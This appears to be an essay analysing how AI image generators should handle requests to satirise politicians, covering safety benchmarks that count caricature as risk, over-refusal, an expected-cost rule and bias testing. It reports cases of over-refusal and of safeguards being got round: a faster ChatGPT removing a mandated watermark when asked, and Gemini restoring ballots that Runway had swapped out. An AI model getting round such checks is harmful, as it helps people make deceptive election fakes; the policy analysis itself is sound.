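Greene and colleagues note that in the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates. Surely some were attempts at deception and others were jokes, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

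### When a caricature counts as a failure

Researchers can make over-refusal worse through the tests they design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, built a set of 6,432 prompts for measuring the safety of image generators. The prompts fall into 14 categories, most of which are uncontroversial, such as explicit pornography or drug crime. Two concern politics:

- **Political figures** covers any image that depicts a political leader or public official. The notes on what makes such pictures risky mention official portraits.
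- **Political metaphor** covers images that express political views or criticism through symbols. Nearly a third of the reasons recorded in this category concern satirical or exaggerated pictures of leaders, including caricatures.

Under these definitions, the drawing of Corvin eating commuters' wallets and the drawing of the king as a pear each count as risky in two ways. Zhang and colleagues score each generator by the proportion of prompts for which it produces a risky picture, so a generator scores worse if it can draw a recognisable president. Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky pictures for about 96% of the prompts on political figures and 94% of those on political metaphor.

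The benchmark scores safeguards in the same way. Zhang and colleagues added several filters to an older version of Stable Diffusion, and its score on political figures fell from 91% to 18%, which the benchmark counts as progress. One of the filters checks for risky words, and its list for political metaphor includes "caricature", "satire", "critique" and "corruption", so it would block a cartoonist who used those words to describe her own work.

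Zhang and colleagues can defend their categories on the grounds that they drew them from the published policies of seven AI companies and services, which contain broad language about politics and offence. The benchmark can also be useful to people who disagree with parts of it. A company subject to a law against insulting the king may want to know whether its filter works, and everyone else can ignore the two political categories.

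Developers often compare models by a single average, and the benchmark reports one across all 14 categories. A developer can therefore raise its score by suppressing either caricature or pornography, even if it has no view about satire. This would be easy to fix by reporting the political categories separately and scoring pictures that deceive viewers apart from pictures that mock someone.

### Whether generators treat politicians equally

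A generator could be strict on average and still be unfair if it produced mocking images of one party's leaders but refused to produce them of the other's. The cleanest test would be to send requests that differ only in the politician's name, repeat them many times, and compare the results.

The 2024 audit offers some evidence on whether image generators favour one party, but it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI blocked prompts about Biden more often than prompts about the other politicians, but most of the prompts came from different headlines for each politician, so the gap may reflect the headlines rather than favouritism. A headline about a coup, for example, is more likely to trigger a filter than one about a rally. Greene and colleagues don't compare the parties. Stability AI's late surge in blocking was greatest for candidates, who came from both parties, so caution about the election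 explains it better than partisanship.

Women made up about four-fifths of the people in minimal clothing in Grok's images. This reflects what users asked for as well as how Grok responded. AI Forensics didn't report how often Grok refused matched requests for women and men, so we can't tell whether it undressed women more readily. The cause of the imbalance hardly matters to the women in the pictures, but it matters for the remedy. If Grok complied equally with every request, a filter that treats everyone alike would still mainly protect women.

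The clearest case of unequal treatment depends on country, and X announced it. Its January restriction applied only where undressing people in images is illegal, so a politician's protection depended on the law where the user was, not where she held office. It did not protect Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, from users in places without such a law. Midjourney, by contrast, blocked pictures of Xi Jinping for users everywhere.

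Filters can also protect famous politicians more than obscure ones. Zhang and colleagues' keyword filter relies partly on a list of politicians' names taken from the benchmark's own prompts. Its 20 most common terms for political figures include 16 people, nine of them American and none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Abraham Lincoln, who died in 1865, is on the list, so the filter would block a cartoon of him but might allow a fake image of a little-known serving minister.

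## How a model could tell satire from abuse

A filter that matches names or words can't tell a cartoon of Edda Corvin from a fake photograph of her, because both requests may use the same words. A model that reads the whole request can do better, but somebody first has to decide what it should look for. Companies, governments and researchers have given four main answers.

### Four positions

**A model could refuse every request for an image of a named politician.** OpenAI tried to do this before 2025. Of the four image tools that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) compared, only ChatGPT Plus prohibited pictures of politicians. The best argument for the rule is that the model doesn't have to recognise satire or guess the user's purpose. Users can't get around the rule by claiming that an image is for a student newspaper, and every party gets the same treatment.

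The main objection is that the rule protects the people citizens have most reason to ridicule. Stapleton and colleagues argue that treating all political figures alike only looks neutral, since refusing to take sides between the powerful and the powerless helps the powerful. The rule also misses a lot of deception, because a misleading image doesn't need to show a politician. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the four tools produced misleading pictures about voting, such as ballots in the trash or militia members intimidating voters, in 59% of runs.

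One position is that a model should allow whatever the law allows. In January 2026, while several governments were acting against Grok, Elon Musk wrote that its "operating principle" was to obey the laws of any given country or state, TechRadar reported. His company's written policy is stricter, so he isn't a pure example of this position. The democratic argument for it is that legislators answer to voters and judges give reasons, while a company that adds its own prohibitions restricts speech without doing either.

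Laws on speech mostly limit what courts may punish, after hearing evidence about what someone published and why. They don't determine what a company should make. The US Supreme Court protected Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell, but no printer had a duty to print it. Many of the pictures in the Grok flood were probably legal where users made them. In countries that jail people for mocking a king, a generator that simply followed the law would have to refuse to mock him.

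One option is to require consent for any likeness, as OpenAI's video app Sora came close to doing for living people. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Sora depicted nobody who hadn't opted in, while Grok depicted all fifteen. A consent rule protects a village councillor as well as a president, and nobody has to prove harm before getting help.

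For satire, though, a consent rule gives the target a veto. The article's title refers to Andrew Cuomo, who released an advertisement while running for mayor of New York with AI-generated scenes of himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Under a consent rule, Cuomo could still make that advertisement, but his critics would need his permission to make a parody in which he drops the bucket. Voters would still see many AI-generated images of politicians, but only flattering ones.

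A government can also take over the power to consent, and the rule then has little to do with a person's control over how her own face is used. In September 2026, the media regulator of the United Arab Emirates warned that AI images of public figures need official approval, according to *Using AI to create images of public figures?* (Ata, 2026).

**One option is to judge each request by its features.** OpenAI moved towards this position in March 2025. Stapleton and colleagues similarly suggest asking whom a picture harms and in what context, and in *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information*, anlen and Cizek want protections for likeness that are more than "binary toggles". This approach is attractive because the wallet drawing, the bedroom picture and the envelope picture raise different problems and so should get different answers.

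Someone or something has to judge whether an image is satire or abuse. *SatireDecoder* (2025) treats getting models to understand satirical images as a research problem in its own right and finds text analysis inadequate for it. A chat model has almost nothing but text to go on when it decides whether to make a new picture. Judging case by case can also let a great deal through. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator made images relaying false claims about candidates in the US midterms in 80% of cases. The results are also hard for users to predict. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT allowed images of about half of the fifteen people.

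The fourth position still seems the best starting point, because the other three give the wrong result for whole classes of pictures even when a model follows them perfectly. The fourth fails mostly when the model misjudges a picture, and clearer instructions can reduce those errors.

### Six questions in order

The instructions could take the form of six questions. The answers to the first three can decide whether the model grants a request, while the last three mostly count for or against it. The order matters because otherwise a user could get a realistic nude of Corvin by adding a good point about rail fares.

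1. **Is the image sexual?** If it would show a real politician naked or in a sexual act, with a lifelike body, the model should refuse. A label doesn't change this, and neither does the user's assurance that she agreed, which the model can't check. The same answer covers edits that put her in underwear or swimwear merely to display her. A crude comic drawing goes on to the next question, with the sexual element counting against it.
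2. **Could viewers take it for a photograph of a real event?** If they could, and the invented event would damage the politician, the model shouldn't produce it in that form. This settles the style of the picture and leaves the subject open.
3. **Does it degrade through race, sex or another group trait?** If the joke depends on contempt for the group, the model should refuse it in any style, but it can offer to keep the criticism and drop the trait.
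4. **Does it address public conduct?** A yes counts strongly in favour. A no counts only slightly against.
5. **Does it bring in relatives or other private people?** This counts against the picture, and settles the matter if the private person is the butt of the joke or a child. An adult brother who received a government contract is part of the story.
6. **Is it part of a campaign against one person?** Repeated requests about one politician prove little. A stated plan to keep sending her the pictures until she resigns is enough to refuse.

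The second question is whether the style and scene together could lead viewers to mistake the image for a real photograph. A lifelike image of Corvin swallowing a two-metre wallet passes this test, but a lifelike image of Corvin asleep in parliament fails, although it is much milder. The model should judge the picture without its caption, but it needn't consider every way the picture could be cropped.

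The model has to distinguish showing a group trait from using it as an insult. Jang, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, recalls that an OpenAI model used to refuse to make a person's eyes look more Asian or a person look heavier, which implied that being Asian or heavy was offensive. A model that won't draw Corvin's wheelchair makes the same mistake. The opposite mistake is to let a familiar comic format excuse the content. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), a study of AI images on 4chan's politics board, describes a parody of a Pixar film poster that appears to ridicule Jewish families through an antisemitic stereotype. WITNESS's *Just Joking!*, a report on satirical deepfakes, warns that some people use comedy "as both a sword and a shield", attacking marginalised groups and then claiming not to have meant it. The model should therefore give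 almost no weight to the word "satire" in a request when judging whether a trait is being used as an insult.

Satire is worth protecting because it comments on public conduct, but whether an image does this doesn't settle whether a model should draw it. One reason is that the model will often miss the point of a joke. It may recognise a reference to a president's trade policy but not one to a row over a village car park, so a rule that required a recognisable point would favour jokes about national politics. When the point is unclear, the model can ask the user to explain it. The user could invent an explanation, but lying gains little when the image is non-sexual and obviously a drawing. If there is no point at all, the result is a rude drawing of someone powerful, which people in a free country are used to.

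The sixth question is the hardest for a model to answer, because the model may see only one conversation. In its ruling on the fake of the Scottish councillor, the Oversight Board noted that local politicians often lack the resources to respond to such fakes, and it asked Meta to increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful ones. A model can apply the first point by becoming suspicious sooner when the target is little known.

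### Offering a drawing instead

If realism is the only problem with a request, the model can offer a picture that makes the same accusation but nobody would mistake for photographic evidence. For example, it could show Corvin taking her envelope in a pen-and-ink drawing, or taking it from an executive the size of a signal box.

Providers already do something like this. The "thinking" mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0, which turns rule-breaking requests into safe ones, produced pictures that broke the rules in 6.7% of hostile tests before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar change, seen from the user's side, in tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. ChatGPT sometimes produced realistic fakes of election fraud in the first round, but by October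 2026 it consistently answered such prompts with cartoons. NewsGuard's figure for the same company looks much worse, but NewsGuard tested false claims about candidates rather than fraud, and a system can be more careful with prompts about fraud than with prompts about people.

Ahmed also describes how a substitution can fail. The testers asked Runway, another generator, for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots. It made the scene but quietly replaced the ballots with ordinary post. The testers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

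That is true of the Runway picture, which was already nearly a finished fake. A realistic Corvin in a car park with an empty hand would be just as bad a compromise, because adding an envelope takes only one more request. A pen-and-ink drawing is much less useful to a forger. He could ask another system to turn it into a photograph, but he could have described the scene to that system in the first place. So the model should judge a substitute by how close it brings someone to the image it refused to make.

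Watermarking a realistic picture is a weaker option. In the Brennan Center's first round, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark and wouldn't remove it. A faster version of ChatGPT removed it when asked. OpenAI has since fixed this, but anyone with an image editor can still remove the watermark.

Making a drawing instead of a realistic image doesn't help when the problem isn't the image's realism. A drawing can show contempt for a race as clearly as a photograph can, and a man who plans to frighten a councillor can do it with cartoons. The model also shouldn't offer an erotic drawing instead of a realistic nude.

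The model should also say what it has changed. If it paints Corvin in watercolour without explaining that this avoids a fake news photograph, the user may think it misunderstood the request. The explanation lets him accept the change, object or go elsewhere. The drawing should keep its invisible provenance mark, but it should not have a caption across the middle. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) recommends labelling even creative uses of synthetic media, because they can cause unintended harm, but in a way that respects the work.

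### Eight requests

Leibowicz and Cardona also urge companies to document how they decide grey-area cases. They cite Synthesia, an AI video company, which classes content as obviously harmful, obviously harmless or in a "gray zone". Most of the eight requests below fall in the gray zone, and a small change in wording would reverse the answer to several of them.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a president as a crying baby after he loses a vote on tariffs. The model should draw it, because it mocks how he reacted to a public defeat. A realistic style is acceptable too, since nobody would mistake the full picture for a real event. The best objection is that someone could crop it to the face and pass it off as a photograph of the president in tears. The model can prevent most of that by giving the head a baby's proportions as well, which also makes a better caricature.

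A model should refuse to swap the suit of Corvin, a minister, for a bikini in a photograph from parliament, because the edit only puts her body on display. If the user wants to say that she was on holiday while the trains froze, the model can offer a cartoon of her on a sun lounger on a snowy platform. A stranger, not Corvin, is choosing to display her body, so the model should refuse the edit even if someone objects that swimwear isn't nudity and that refusing treats a woman's body as shameful.

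If a user asks for an image of a senator kneeling before a donor, the model should draw it as an obvious cartoon, with the donor's cheque in view. The posture is humiliating, but it makes a claim about whom the senator serves. A photorealistic version could be mistaken for a photo of a real event, so the model should offer the cartoon instead. A harder problem is that kneeling in front of someone can suggest oral sex, particularly if the senator is a woman, and some users will want that. The model can avoid this by, for instance, having the senator kiss the donor's ring or polish the donor's shoe at arm's length. If the user keeps asking to move the senator's head closer, the request has become sexual.

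If a user asks for a fake photograph of a politician being arrested, the model should refuse and offer a cartoon of the politician in a striped prison suit. An arrest is plausible and damaging, and the photograph would spread easily and viewers would treat it as evidence. The answer should be the same even if prosecutors really have charged the politician and the user objects that the picture only illustrates the news. The picture would still invent the handcuffs, the expression and the struggle, and people would remember those details.

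Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of the prime minister as the naked emperor, parading in nothing but a crown while advisers admire his robes. The model should draw it, with a comic body and no sexual activity. The nudity comes from the story and makes the point that nobody around him dares to tell the truth. The consent argument is weak when nobody could mistake the body for his. But users could also use the phrase "cartoon style" to request an anatomically convincing nude with a thin outline, so the model has to judge the body itself, whatever the style is called. If the provider bans all nudity, the model can use the advisers' heads to block the view.

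**A candidate as an animal.** A model should be willing to draw a candidate who keeps changing parties as a chameleon, but it should refuse to draw a Black candidate as an ape, whatever the stated reason. Zhang and colleagues list animal metaphors for political groups among the risky content in their safety benchmark, which would rule out the chameleon too if it stood for a party. A narrower rule against images like the ape is hard to apply because insults that compare people to animals differ between languages and countries. A model that recognizes the American ones may still draw something vile about a minority in Myanmar. This is a reason to test the model country by country, not to ban all animal caricatures.

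Suppose a user asks for a picture of the fifteen-year-old son of Corvin, a minister, as a spoiled brat riding first class on the railway for free. The model should refuse to draw the boy, because he holds no office and his classmates will see the picture. It should instead offer to draw Corvin handing out free passes to a queue of faceless relatives. Perks for a minister's family are a public matter, and the user could still criticise them with this cartoon. If the son were thirty and sat on the railway's board, the model could draw him.

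Suppose a user spends an evening generating forty pictures of a village councillor, including ones of her as a clown, a sack of potatoes and a leaking tap. None of them breaks any rule, but he then writes that he is sending each one to her phone until she quits. The model should decline to make more pictures of her in that conversation. This does penalise candour, because a user who kept quiet would have received the next picture, but once he has disclosed the harassment, the model can't reasonably keep supplying pictures for it.

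### What a mistake costs

Any system that answers such requests will mistakenly refuse some satire and produce some abuse. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms should ask which kinds of error to prefer. Her opening example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. The software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while advertisements from some of the profiteers it was meant to catch stayed up.

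A simple rule makes the choice explicit. Let *p* be the chance that a request is abusive, *H* the harm if the model fulfils an abusive request, and *B* the value lost if it refuses a legitimate one. Fulfilling the request has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. So the model should refuse when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*).

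If the harm of fulfilling an abusive request is 20 times the value lost by refusing a legitimate one, the model should refuse once the probability of abuse reaches 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that threshold, about 95% of the people asking mean well, but fulfilling the one abusive request among 21 does as much damage as refusing the other 20. For a crude drawing of a president, the harm might be only half the value lost. The threshold then rises to two-thirds, so the model should draw it unless abuse is considerably more likely than not.

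The rule can also assess a third option, a drawn version of the picture. If *B* is 1, *H* is 20 and *p* is 10%, making the realistic picture has an expected loss of 2, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9. If the drawn version keeps 80% of the value for honest users and does 5% of the harm when dishonest users get it, its expected loss is 0.1 from the harm plus 0.18 from the lost value. The total of 0.28 is much lower than for either of the other options.

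These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the harm of a fake arrest photograph in the same units as the pleasure and political value of a joke, and the harm and the benefits fall on different people. The chance of abuse is also hard to estimate. Both harm and value should include only what this generator adds, since an abuser may have other tools and a cartoonist may be able to draw the image by hand. The formula is still useful because people must state their assumptions to use it. For example, someone who wants to refuse the crying baby image has to claim either that most people who ask for it are abusers or that it does serious damage.

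For realistic sexual images, a flat rule is probably better than judging each image separately. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) imagine a button that would painlessly stop one man from assaulting another, which nearly everyone would press. They then imagine a button that stops every assault as Canadian law defines it, which is any intentional touching without consent. This choice is harder because the button would also prevent comforting hugs and slaps on the back. They conclude that prevention suits acts that a rule can specify tightly, that carry high stakes, and that fall under stable and widely shared norms, while context-dependent speech is better left to remedies afterwards.

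A lifelike nude of a politician made without her consent meets all three conditions fairly well, but the category of "degrading" pictures meets none of them, because the word covers both the slap and the hug. Chiao and Harel add that people who break a norm force others to reconsider whether it is worth keeping, and that society loses this if software makes the breach impossible. This is a good reason to allow caricatures such as a king drawn as a pear, but it is hard to see what society would learn from another fake nude of a minister.

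The formula itself supports a flat rule. If a realistic nude is abusive because the person shown did not consent, the chance of abuse is close to 100% for almost any politician, whatever the user's mood. Refusing loses little value, because the satirist can still have a cartoon. Case-by-case judgement also lets a determined user keep trying invented excuses. If each excuse works one time in fifty, someone who tries fifty independent excuses has about a 64% chance of getting the picture. A flat rule makes no exceptions for excuses, although the software that enforces it can still fail. But it also blocks a few legitimate pictures, including realistic satire like *South Park*'s and images that a politician agreed to.

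### The swap test

A model could apply all six questions and still treat one party more harshly than another. To check, a tester can change only the politician's party or sex and see whether the answer stays the same. If the model draws a conservative prime minister as a crying baby, it should draw a socialist one the same way. The tester has to repeat each request many times, because answers vary from run to run. If the model draws one leader in 90 attempts out of 100 and the rival in 60, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester also has to compare the pictures, because a model can accept both requests but make one leader look ridiculous and the other sweet.

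A model may treat individual politicians differently for innocent reasons. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT drew JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York, but refused about half of the fifteen people. The refusals could reflect bias or the opt-out that OpenAI offered public figures. Meta's generator refused only Taylor Swift, who isn't a politician. Meta AI and Grok both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's rival, but failed to produce a good likeness, so results can differ even when a model is equally willing to draw each politician. It is safer to test for bias with invented politicians, or with groups of real ones who are about equally famous.

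Swapping the politician's sex can mislead in a different way. A shirtless male minister and a topless female one are wearing the same amount of clothing, but the pictures affect them differently. Shultz found that sexual deepfakes of politicians overwhelmingly target women, so the likely harm and the chance of abuse are both higher for the woman. The same formula can therefore give different answers for the two pictures without any prejudice. A better swap keeps the picture's function constant by asking for a sexualised image of each politician. The model should refuse both requests, and it fails the test if it undresses the man because nobody seems to object.

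Race raises the same problem. A model should respond differently to a request to depict a candidate as an ape if the candidate is Black rather than white, because the comparison has long been used as a racist insult against Black people.

Swapping the party can remove the joke. If Corvin's opponent kept fares down, a drawing of the opponent eating wallets makes a false charge, and a model that hesitates over it isn't favouring the opponent's party. The drag pictures of politicians who oppose LGBTQ rights show this more clearly. One showed Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, in drag inside a library to mock his record on book bans. The same picture of a gay politician who supports LGBTQ rights would lose that criticism, and what remains may be an old taunt about gay men. A fair test has to swap the conduct along with the name, for example by pairing DeSantis with a left-wing politician whose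 own policies clash with the costume.

A changed answer in the swap test doesn't prove bias, but the provider must give a reason for it, and that reason should come from the six questions. The provider can treat someone differently for being a private citizen, but not for belonging to the other party. An unchanged answer proves even less, because a generator that refuses all requests for images of politicians passes the test, and so does one that will make fake nudes of anyone.
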